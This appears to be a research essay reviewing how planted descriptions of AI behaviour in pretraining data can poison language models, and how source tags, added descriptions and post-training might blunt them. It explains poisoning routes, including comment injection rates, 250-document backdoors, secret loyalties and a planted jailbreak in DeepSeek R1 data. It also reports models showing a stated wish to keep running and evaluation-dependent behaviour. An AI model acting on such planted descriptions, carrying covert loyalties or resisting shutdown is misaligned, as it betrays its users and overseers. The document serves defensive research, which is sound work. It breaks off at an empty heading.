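# Defending language models against planted descriptions of AI behaviour without detecting the documents

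## What is a descriptive poison, and what does it mean to defend without finding it?

A descriptive poison is a description of an AI system's behaviour that an attacker plants in a language model's training data to make the model behave that way. The more familiar kind of poisoned data consists of examples of the unwanted behaviour, which the model copies, but a descriptive poison need not contain any. It can work because language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI systems, and this text sometimes changes how they behave.

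The obvious defence is to find the planted documents and delete them, but a developer can also leave them in and train the model so that they do little harm. The developer can mark each document with its source, so that the model learns to treat an anonymous comment differently from text the developer vouches for. They can add many accurate descriptions of the assistant they want, or rely on later stages of training to override what the model learned earlier. None of these methods requires knowing which documents are planted, or whether any are. It is much less clear whether they work against a determined attacker.

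### How a language model becomes an assistant

The first and by far the largest stage of building an assistant is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text called the corpus. Much of the corpus comes from the public web, and it is far too big for anyone to read in full. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not yet reliably act as an assistant.

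Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining. The task is usually still prediction, but on selected, higher-quality data. Some developers also use this stage to add documents about how an AI should behave.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Preference training then shifts the model towards answers that people or other models prefer. After that, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and companies usually curate that data in private, so an outsider who wants to tamper with a model can reach the pretraining corpus much more easily.

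### Acting on a description

Training a model on a description of behaviour might not change how the model behaves. It might learn that a certain chatbot answers in German the way it learns the capital of Peru, as a fact to repeat when asked. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots, each with a quirk. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark replies with a country's calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on descriptions of these chatbots. The training data contained no examples of any of the seven answering a question. Finally, they asked the model to answer ordinary questions as Pangolin, using a prompt that named the chatbot but gave no hint of German.

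At first this failed. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model behaved as described on at most 6% of questions, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%, averaged over the seven quirks. This is called out-of-context learning, where the model acts on a fact from its training data that the prompt does not mention. When the data included paraphrases and some worked examples from other chatbots, larger models did better than smaller ones.

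17% is low, and it may not carry over to real training. The experiment used fine-tuning on a small artificial dataset. In pretraining, a few descriptions would sit among a huge amount of unrelated text, which might make them harder for the model to retrieve, or easier, since a model that knows more about the world has more to connect them to. Berglund and colleagues mention both possibilities. Models also did worse when they had to combine two facts. When the prompt identified the chatbot only by an alias, such as the assistant of the fictitious company that made it, the best model scored 9%.

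A further experiment in the same paper is more worrying. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews. The reward was up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German, which nothing in the prompt suggested. Models that had earlier trained on the Pangolin descriptions found the German reward quickly, and after 500 steps they were answering in German 88% of the time. Models that had trained on the same data without the Pangolin documents never found it. So a description that has a modest effect alone can determine what a model learns in later training, if that training happens to reward the behaviour described. The researchers designed the reward to show this, and an outside attacker could not rely on later training having a suitable reward.

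### Why descriptions of AI might shape the assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that a model must learn to simulate many characters, or personas, to predict text by and about all sorts of people. These personas include real humans, fictional characters and the computers in science fiction. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

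On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into code without telling the user is probably not a conscientious professional and may well be malicious, so training a model to do this shifts it towards a malicious Assistant in general. This would explain why models trained only on insecure code have expressed a wish to harm humans. Plain assertions about the Assistant would be evidence too, which is how Marks and colleagues explain the German result. They also cite an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025) that is closer to a planted behaviour. Hua's team trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents claiming that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it knew, or could infer, that it was under evaluation.

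The account also predicts that text about AI in general should affect how the assistant behaves, even if it names no particular model. One of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on what the corpus contains about how AIs behave. For example, Marks and colleagues started an answer on behalf of Claude Opus 4 with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in making paperclips as the goal. This goal is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded it. They also point to pretraining experiments in which a larger share of good or bad descriptions of AI shifted the finished assistant's behaviour in the same direction.

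The proposers of this account say they are unsure how complete it is, and they leave open that a model might have some source of goal-directed behaviour outside any persona. There is also evidence that the assistant picks up behaviour from characters who are not AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about humans. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

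*Story Imprinting* suggests that this result may conflict with the persona selection model. It is not clear that it does, because Marks and colleagues count humans among the personas the Assistant draws on, and *Story Imprinting* also found that the assistant takes more from characters who resemble it. Either way, a defence that deals only with text about AI would miss a poison that describes people.

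### The attacker

The attacker considered here is an outsider who can put text on the public web, some of which may end up in a pretraining corpus. They cannot see or change the developer's code, private data or model weights, and they do not know the training recipe, which includes the data sources, their proportions and the post-training. They want the model to learn a hidden behaviour, which it shows in some situations but ordinary testing is likely to miss. If a particular feature of the input switches the behaviour on, that feature is the trigger.

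Covert loyalty is the example that worries people most. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an orientation that someone deliberately gives a model to advance a specific actor's interests, without telling the people who use or audit it. The actor, or principal, might be a government, a company or a single executive. Loyalties range from those triggered by a single password to those active in every conversation where the principal has something to gain. The resulting behaviour ranges from one fixed action to whatever the model judges would help the principal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built narrow versions by fine-tuning. It is an open question whether current methods can produce the broad kind, and doing so from the outside, with web text alone, must be harder still.

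Besides outsiders, possible attackers include insiders at AI companies, foreign powers with advanced hacking skills and misaligned AI systems, according to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). An insider who can edit the data pipeline could presumably edit the source tags too, so a defence built on tags depends on the developer still controlling its own infrastructure.

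Outsiders have already planted text in the training data of at least one well-known model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that later became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text let users get around the model's safety guardrails.

For text on the web to reach a training corpus, a crawler has to fetch the page, software has to extract the text, and the developer's filters have to let it through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of this for public comment sections by simulation, without posting anything on real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in open corpora, and found comments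 on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments with their own text. It survived text extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters of Dolma 3, one of the open corpora. The product of these three numbers is about 0.13%.

An attempt to inject text into a randomly chosen page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the corpus. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is only 0.067%, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13% of documents. Getting 250 documents into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues think automation makes feasible. The injected text was also short, averaging under 40 words, so the poison rate, meaning the share of training tokens that the attacker controls, would be well below the share of documents. The estimate is based on one open pipeline.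 Commercial developers may crawl and filter differently, and some sites with comments will have bot protection that the scan could not detect.

To affect the finished model, a poison must also survive post-training. Graf and colleagues also pretrained small models on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured brand. At a poison rate of 0.1%, preference for that brand rose by 19 percentage points in their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), but only 2.6 points of the rise remained after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. The smallest model (65 million parameters) kept more of the effect, 7.4 points out of 18.6. These results are mildly reassuring about post-training, but a brand preference is very different from a hidden behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining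 Poisoning*, found that hidden behaviours planted by plain statements in ordinary prose can survive clean post-training.

### Why not just find the documents?

A developer could try to filter out these documents, but there are good reasons not to rely on a filter alone. A descriptive poison reads like ordinary prose, without the odd strings or chat formatting that would make it easy to search for. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite web text before training removes cruder poisons but lets about two-thirds of planted claims through. The number of documents may also be small. Souly and colleagues (2025) planted simple backdoors (hidden behaviours tied to a trigger) in models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 documents, a tiny fraction of a web-scale corpus. Honest text about AI also looks the same as planted text. In July 2025, for instance, it emerged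 that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. An accurate news report of this describes a model that defers to a particular person, as do safety papers on secret loyalties and a good deal of science fiction. A filter strict enough to remove every planted description would also remove much of this text.

Detection still has some chance of working, however. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a general loyalty is probably harder to instil than a fixed response to a fixed trigger. If so, the attacker needs more documents, and a filter has more chances to catch them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still argues that inspecting content is not enough by itself, largely because some attacks pass on traits through data that looks unrelated to them, though these attacks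 are different from descriptive poisons. Developers should probably filter, and also try to find out what happens when the filter misses something.

### Three defences that leave the text in

Two of the three defences began as remedies for a problem that involves no attacker. In March 2025, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that predictions of bad AI behaviour might help bring it about. For example, a model trained on a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals. The essay called for researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies at small scale, and then have an industry lab try the best ones at large scale. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* has since described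 the same worry, calling it self-fulfilling misalignment.

One remedy raised in the discussion around the essay was conditional pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each text given a tag, such as a web domain or a special token marking the type of document. In principle, the model can then learn that text with a certain tag describes AIs in a certain way, without taking the description as true of itself. *Pretraining language models with human preferences* had already proposed the underlying idea of keeping undesirable text in the corpus while steering the model away from imitating it.

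The essay's other relevant proposal was to "upweight" positive data, now usually called upsampling. The developer raises the share of documents that describe a well-behaved AI, generating them if necessary. If the model treats descriptions as evidence about the Assistant, plenty of good evidence should outweigh a little bad evidence. TurnTrout also proposed filtering, but that requires finding the text to remove.

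Developers post-train their models anyway, so no essay had to propose relying on post-training as a defence. It is natural to hope that it determines how the assistant behaves, whatever the corpus contained.

Some objections in the comments on TurnTrout's essay also apply when there is an attacker. The commenter Raemon wanted to use AI to help align more powerful AI, and did not see how a model could do this without knowing how alignment fails. TurnTrout replied that the aim was never to keep models ignorant. A model can know that deception exists, but training it on the claim that AIs deceive may make it more deceptive. A defence that leaves the text in the training data depends on this distinction between what a model knows and what it is disposed to do.

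Bronson Schoen raised a different difficulty. The essay had cited an analysis that traced a model's stated wish to keep running back to the training documents that most influenced it. The most influential was a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the second was a passage about an exhausted man facing a snake, with no AI in it. Removing the HAL script would still leave the model with plenty of material on self-preservation.

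Another commenter, aggliu, worried that giving the good persona its own token might also make the opposite persona easier to elicit, so that a single jailbreak would bring out all the bad behaviours at once. TurnTrout asked for empirical evidence. In reply, aggliu pointed to the insecure-code result, which is suggestive but didn't involve such a token.

### Three levels of evidence

TurnTrout's problem is gloomy writing about AI, which comes from thousands of people with no common purpose and pushes the model towards a general stereotype. An attacker can choose a specific behaviour to push it towards. This difference matters a great deal for what an experiment can show.

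The weakest level of evidence is a test with no attacker. Researchers take a corpus with the usual mix of writing about AI, or add generic good and bad descriptions, and check whether a defence makes the model behave better on average. A good result is useful, but it does not guarantee that the defence works against planted descriptions. Suppose a million documents describe an assistant as honest and kind, and a few hundred describe it as favouring one company whenever a certain kind of contract comes up. The million documents hardly bear on that situation, so a model could learn both descriptions, favouring the company on those contracts and being honest and kind everywhere else. This is an inference, not an experimental result, but it is hard to see why the general descriptions would have to override the specific ones.

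A stronger test uses a targeted poison, which is text planted to affect one behaviour, model, beneficiary or situation. Researchers measure how often the planted behaviour appears with and without the defence, usually as the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce the behaviour. This rate means little without the number of attempts per prompt, because a behaviour that appears once in 32 tries counts as a success if the tester allows 32 tries but mostly as a failure if the tester allows one.

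The strongest evidence that a defence works comes from testing it against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison around it. Such an attacker would look for a way into trusted sources if the defence relies on source tags, or pick a situation that the descriptions don't cover if it relies on added descriptions. Forethought's note on data poisoning describes how to run such a test for filters and audits. The defending team first settles on its methods. The attacking team then tries to get a poison past them, getting more access until it succeeds: more poisoned data, practice against the unchanged defence, and a look inside the model midway through training. After that, the attack stays the same while the defenders try to improve their methods.

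No published study seems to have tested either source tags or added descriptions in a similar way, or against a targeted descriptive poison that stays fixed.

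## How does training with source tags work?

Source tags give a language model information that ordinary pretraining leaves out, namely where each text comes from. Human readers use this information all the time. Web pages about Apple's Tim Cook, for example, include biographies and a meme about how Tim no longer cooks. A reader who sees the name of the site knows how seriously to take each one, but a model trained without tags gets only the words.

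### The procedure

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a tag at the top of every training document. The tag is the domain name of the source website, which most web corpora already record. The model then trains in the usual way, predicting each token from everything before it, including the tag. The researchers did not train the model to predict the tag itself, because doing so gave slightly worse results in early runs. If one domain name mostly precedes encyclopedia articles and another mostly precedes insults, the model can reduce its errors by learning to write differently after each name.

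A model trained only on tagged text does worse when given text without a tag. When Gao and colleagues trained such a model and tested it without tags, it averaged 50.3 on ten standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, against 55.7 for an ordinary model. They fixed this with a cooldown, in which they left out the tags for the last 10% of training and changed nothing else. This raised the average to 56.7. A 20% cooldown worked about as well, and a 30% cooldown slightly worse.

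Whoever runs the trained model can put a tag in front of the prompt or leave it out. The tag doesn't have to be a real address, because a model that has seen thousands of domain names can interpret an invented one if the name suggests a kind of site, such as a quiz site or a forum.

The cooldown could let planted text reach the model without tags. In these experiments, the cooldown text came from the same kind of corpus as the rest of the training text. If an attacker's 250 documents were spread evenly through such a corpus, about a tenth of them, or roughly 25, would appear in the cooldown, the stage that teaches the model how to behave without tags. A developer could use only text from trusted sources for the cooldown. That seems an obvious precaution, but it is an inference from how the procedure works. Gao and colleagues were trying to make training more efficient, so they had no reason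 to test it.

### From control codes to labels for bad text

The idea is older than the current interest in data poisoning. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters at Salesforce on text with "control codes" in front, so that users could control the style of its writing. Most of the codes named a source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or one of 45 sections of Reddit. For general web pages, the code was the page's full address. Given the words "a knife", the model wrote a scene of terror under the code for horror stories, and under the code for reviews it wrote that the knife does the job well. Users could also make up addresses. When an address contained an actor's name, the model wrote about his acting career if the address also included the word "style", and about his politics if it included "politics".

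Tomasz Korbak and colleagues turned this into a safety method in *Pretraining language models with human preferences*. A classifier scored every sentence for offensiveness, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on the score. The model, which had only 124 million parameters, trained on both kinds. To generate text, they started it off with the "good" marker and blocked it from producing either marker afterwards. The average toxicity score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The same method also reduced badly formatted code and leaks of personal information.

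In that experiment, the researchers left 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability and barely reduced its safety. This was a forerunner of the cooldown. They also had another language model search for prompts that would bring out the bad behaviour, and the labelled model resisted much better than an ordinary one. On personal information, ten rounds of searching did as much damage to it as one round did to a model that got its labels only in fine-tuning. But the damage kept growing with each round, with no clear sign of levelling off.

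*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a single tag, meaning roughly "potentially unsafe content". The tag was inserted at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length, and never in safe text. Here the model learns to predict the tag, so the tag can serve as a warning. During generation, the software keeps several candidate continuations, checks how likely the tag is to be the next token after each, and discards the half where it is most likely. It then picks the most plausible of the rest.

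Maini and colleagues combined the tag with rewritten versions of harmful web pages, examples of refusals, and moral education. With the full package, a model of 1.7 billion parameters complied with 8.4% of harmful requests, down from 38.8%. They measured this after further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The data changes alone had lowered the rate to 20.0%, so the tag and the search procedure apparently account for the rest of the drop. The rate was about 8% when the tag was used in pretraining, but about 30% when it was introduced only in fine-tuning.

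These results are not direct evidence for source tags, because the "good" marker and the harmfulness tag both depend on a classifier's judgment of the text, while a source tag depends only on where the crawler found the page. A classifier would probably rate a descriptive poison in calm, ordinary prose as good and safe. A quality label is a softer kind of filter that demotes suspicious text instead of deleting it, so it fails on the same documents as an ordinary filter.

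### What domain names do to a model

Gao and colleagues trained models of four sizes with domain names and a cooldown, and compared each with an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The scores are averages over the ten benchmarks, with no tag in the prompt.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary pretraining | Tags, then cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
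| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

These gains are small, but they matter because training is expensive. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the tags saved a third of the data. The researchers could afford only one run of each experiment. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run on three different sets of text, and the averages differed by at most 0.2 points.

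The choice of tag still changes the model's behaviour after a cooldown, which is the more interesting result for a defence. On a test of everyday knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% untagged, 53.6% with the address of 4chan (an anonymous image board known for offensive posts), and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. Starting from Wikipedia's domain name also made freely generated text less toxic. This happened in the ordinary model too, presumably because web pages often contain addresses, but the effect was stronger in the model trained with tags.

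Gao and colleagues also tried replacing every domain name with a random string, using the same string each time for a given site. The average was again 56.7, so the model only needs to know which documents come from the same site, not what the site's name means. This is encouraging because a model could learn what a site is like from its contents, without already knowing its reputation. But when a site is new or has only a few pages, a random string gives the model no useful information about it. The benchmark average also doesn't measure whether the model believes some sites more than others.

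The researchers have two guesses about why tags help. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, which would amount to a kind of trust. Or it may just organise what it learns better, without learning which sources are good, though this might still keep what it learned from one source somewhat separate from the rest. The researchers did not settle which guess is right. They also did not study what happens to the tags' effect in post-training, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use tags in an assistant. One response is to keep using the tags, as Maini and colleagues did when they put some tagged examples into their fine-tuning data. Synthetic persona pretraining goes further and has a token for the assistant itself.

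### Which tags help, and with what

The gain from domain names may depend on the setting. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) repeated the recipe with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The tagged and ordinary models both averaged 46.7 on nine benchmarks. The researchers suggest that differences in the data, model or test software could explain the lack of improvement.

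Full page addresses did help. Fan and colleagues left the tag empty on a random 10% of the corpus throughout training, instead of using a cooldown, so that the model could work without a tag at any point. With full addresses on the rest, the model averaged 47.8 and needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary one. But those results used five worked examples in each prompt. With none, it scored 46.9 against the ordinary model's 46.7. Their explanation is that an untagged prompt has to be long enough for the model to infer what kind of text it is.

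Two coarser tags did not speed up training. One was an educational quality score rounded to one of three values, and the other combined 24 topics with 24 formats. Adding the quality score to the address removed the address's benefit, and the average fell to 46.1.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) made the same tags finer in a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*. They kept a second digit of the quality score and let a language model describe each document's topic and format in its own words instead of choosing from a list. Both finer versions reached 47.3, while the coarse ones stayed at 46.6 and 46.7. The parts of an address also carried different information, since the domain name alone gave 47.2, the rest of the address 46.9 and the two together 47.7.

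Fan and colleagues think finer tags work better because they help the model to represent what is in a document. They trained small classifiers to identify a document's topic from the model's internal activity, and these worked somewhat better for models with fine tags. Coarse tags may also add little that the model can't work out for itself. When there are only three quality levels, a few sentences are often enough to place a page in one of them. Another experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. The researchers put the same five new, meaningless tokens in front of every text, and the average still rose to 47.1. The model's attention to those tokens differed between good and bad documents, so it may have used them to keep its own quality score.

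A defender needs tags that change a model's behaviour, whether or not they speed up training, and coarse tags can do that. For a model trained with topic and format tags, putting suitable tags in front of the benchmark questions raised its score from 46.7 to 47.5. *Pretraining language models with human preferences* used only two markers and reduced toxicity more than tenfold. So a simple label for trusted and untrusted sources might still work.

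If a developer tags each page with its domain name, a comment that an attacker leaves under a newspaper article gets the newspaper's tag. To prevent this, the developer would have to tag comments separately from articles, which requires using each page's structure as well as its address.

### Why choosing a tag could suppress a planted behaviour

The argument for tags as a defence rests on a short piece of probability. Suppose the model has to continue some text, the context, and has no tag. Every possible continuation comes from some source, so the probability of a continuation is the sum, over all sources, of the probability that the continuation and that source occur together. Each of those joint probabilities is the chance of the source given the context, multiplied by the chance of the continuation given both. This gives

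p(text | context) = sum over sources of p(text | context, source) × p(source | context)

An untagged model implicitly infers the source of what it is reading, and its behaviour is an average over the possible sources. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain a weakness of ordinary models. The last factor, the model's estimate of the source, depends on the context, so whoever writes the context can control it. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can push the model towards behaving like a Reddit user.

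Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has learned a planted behaviour from posts on an anonymous forum. It shows the behaviour 80% of the time when the source is an anonymous forum and 2% of the time when the source is developer documentation. An untagged prompt looks mostly like documentation, so the model implicitly assigns a 90% probability to documentation and 10% to the forum. The behaviour then appears 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8% of the time. If the developer fixes the tag to "developer documentation", the source is no longer uncertain and the rate falls to 2%.

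The benefit is larger when the prompt is hostile. If a user's forum-like writing raises the forum's share to 60%, the untagged model shows the behaviour 48.8% of the time. With the tag fixed, the figure should stay at 2%.

Very small changes to a text can shift the guess. Keskar and colleagues used their control codes in reverse to calculate the most probable source of a sentence. For "Global warming is a lie" with a full stop, the top three sources included a Reddit section on conspiracies. Without the full stop, that section dropped out of the top three and one for simple explanations came first. The model's own output also affects the guess, because each sentence it writes becomes context for the next. An untagged model that happens to start in the style of a forum will tend to continue in that style.

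The formula also shows that the method has limits, because fixing the tag removes the guess about the source but does not lower the 2%. If the attempts are independent, a user who can try 32 times has about a 48% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. I also assumed the 2%, which stands for how far the planted behaviour spreads from the forum posts to text with a different tag. Whether models discount unreliable sources in this way is an empirical question. A neural network does not store a separate model for each source, so what it learns under one tag may well affect what it does under the others.

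The tag's effect can be strengthened by running the model with and without the tag and exaggerating the difference between the two predictions. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues did this with a factor of 1.5. In the invented example, that would lower the behaviour's probability from 2% to about 0.9%, if the behaviour is a single yes-or-no choice. But they used the technique to get more relevant continuations of prompts about health and history, and the exaggerated predictions are no longer proper estimates of anything. The technique also amplifies any other differences between tagged and untagged text, so a defender would have to check for side effects.

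### A control channel that the prompt cannot write to

The calculation assumed that a fixed tag settles which source the text comes from. In practice, the tag is a few tokens at the start of the input, followed by the prompt. A user can write a long passage that contradicts the tag, or type a different tag. The model reads all of this as one stream, and nothing in how it is built makes the tag override the text after it.

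Castillo and colleagues dealt with this by changing the architecture. In their main model, Mancelle-3B, a decoder reads and writes text like any language model, and a separate encoder receives a list of features that the coming passage should or should not have. The decoder can read the encoder's output at every step, but no information flows from the decoder to the encoder, so nothing in the text can alter that output.

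To train the model, the researchers cut documents into segments and ran each one through an existing model, Gemma 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of more interpretable features, and grouped the features they kept into 844 units with short descriptions. For each segment, the model's encoder received some units that were present and some that were absent, and the decoder learned to predict the text with the encoder's help. The researchers also spliced unrelated pieces of text together, which made the preceding words less informative, so the decoder had to rely more on the encoder.

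They then set the channel to make the model bring a certain concept into its answers, and let attackers try to prevent this. The attackers could add text to the end of each instruction but could not touch the channel. In one test, where a language model proposed up to eight such additions per concept, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original concept score. Two stronger open models of similar size, which had the concept as an instruction in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%. In another test, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning defeated 2 of 37 concepts in Mancelle-3B and up to 95% of them in the comparison models.

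In a harsher test, the attacker had full access to the model's gradients and used them to tune four artificial tokens that did not have to correspond to any word. Mancelle-3B still kept 81% of its score. An older open model, Pythia-2.8B, kept at most 42%, even though the researchers had fine-tuned it to follow similar steering signals in its prompt.

These comparisons mix several differences in training, so a smaller experiment may be more informative. The researchers trained a 400-million-parameter version of their design and a conventional model of about the same size, using the same data and recipe. After the attacks, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the presence of the concept, while the conventional model scored at most 0.83.

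Mancelle-3B is somewhat worse than Pythia-2.8B on most general benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to having repeated their training data nearly ten times. They repeated it because labelling enough text to avoid any repetition would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining itself. Domain names, by contrast, take no computing power to produce. An attacker who can write directly into the model's internal activity can still weaken the control about as much as in other models. And if nobody sets the channel, the model fills it with its own prediction of what comes next, which depends on the text so far. The prompt therefore regains some influence, although Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the model's internals.

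All of these attacks are hostile prompts. Nobody planted anything in Mancelle's training data, and the one-way channel would not block planted documents, because the decoder learns from every document in the corpus. The labels also describe what a passage is about, not who wrote it. A planted passage would get labels that fit its content, and the decoder would learn to write the same way whenever those labels came up. A developer could send source tags through such a channel instead, which should make it much harder for a prompt to change what the model treats as the source. The model would then show the planted behaviour as often as it had learned to under the trusted tag (2% in the example), and no architecture guarantees that this rate is low.

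## Do source tags limit what a model takes from a planted document?

In small experiments with invented facts, a model that has learned which tags are reliable learns less from a document with an unreliable tag. No published experiment seems to have shown that this effect stops an assistant from behaving as a planted document describes. The 2% rate in the earlier example, for a behaviour learned from a forum appearing under a trusted tag, is still a guess.

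Most experiments on source reliability measure only what a model will say, but a model can repeat a document's claims about an assistant without behaving that way itself. When Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly with enough data, but they improved much less at acting on them.

### Learning which tag to trust

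The closest experiment is by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave most of 4,000 famous people an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Some training documents were questions and answers that used only the alias, for example that xyz was a queen. Others were definitions linking an alias to a name, for example xyz to Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random six-character strings that meant nothing to the model at the start.

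In the first stage of training, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions together with questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, the model might read an unreliable definition that abc is Socrates and also an answer that abc lived in the United Kingdom. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag.

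The researchers then asked untagged questions about the new aliases. The model answered as if a definition were true more often when that definition had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call this difference "small but significant", and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. It appeared even though nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well.

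This is encouraging for tags, because the model applied what it had learned about a source to new documents from that source. But the model still learned some of the false definitions despite the unreliable tag. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition, even though it had seen correct answers about both. The experiment measured only answers to questions about people, so it can't show whether a tag would stop a model from acting on a description of an assistant.

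The effect also appeared in other models, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a small image classifier. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size, which is a good sign for larger models. But it depended on how the researchers worded the definitions. When they put the name before the alias, the model could hardly use the definitions, and the tag made no difference for the direct questions. The datasets were also artificial, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave it to future work to look for the effect in data like that of real language models.

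### Why a tag might change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One concerns the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters. If a definition and the matching answers push in similar directions, training on the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage, these directions agreed more closely for definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers suspect that the randomness of training on small batches of examples produces this agreement. The tags' effect did shrink as they increased the batch size, and it nearly vanished when each batch held almost the whole dataset. But the model also got worse at everything else, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

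The other explanation is that the model stores tagged definitions in slightly different places and learns to retrieve mainly from where the reliable ones are stored. To test this, the researchers tried to identify which tag an alias's definition had carried from the model's internal activity as it answered a question, but they could not do so with the standard wording. The model therefore probably does not recall the tag and then use it to accept or reject the definition.

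The difference between these explanations matters to a defender. If the tag mostly affects how strongly a document changes the model during training, some of the protection should remain when the finished assistant runs without tags. A developer who discovers a bad source after training also couldn't fix the problem just by telling the model to distrust it. Both points are inferences.

The model may have learned that one tag means "true" and the other "false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain the other things it has read. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find the true/false reading insightful, but they point out that it would not have predicted their results. When they used the words "is" and "is not" as the tags, without any first stage, the model absorbed the "is" statements better on questions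 about names but not on questions such as where people lived.

On any of these accounts, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data, whether or not it is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could poison a model because so many documents seem to support them.

### Choosing between two sources that disagree

Berglund and colleagues ran a similar test with descriptions of AI systems, which are closer to a descriptive poison. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unsourced descriptions, each matching one of the two outlets. TechNews's reliability was the share of these unsourced descriptions that matched its own. The researchers then asked the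 model what the other 20 chatbots do.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model followed the more reliable source more often than that source was right. When TechNews was right three times out of four, the model followed it 92% of the time. This helps if the planted text is in the less reliable source and an honest description is in the more reliable one, but it does harm if the planted text is in the more reliable source.

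In this experiment the model only had to recall a description. The researchers also tested whether it behaved as the more reliable source described, which is very close to what a developer needs to know. They called those early results inconclusive and left the question for later work.

### A tag when most of the corpus is junk

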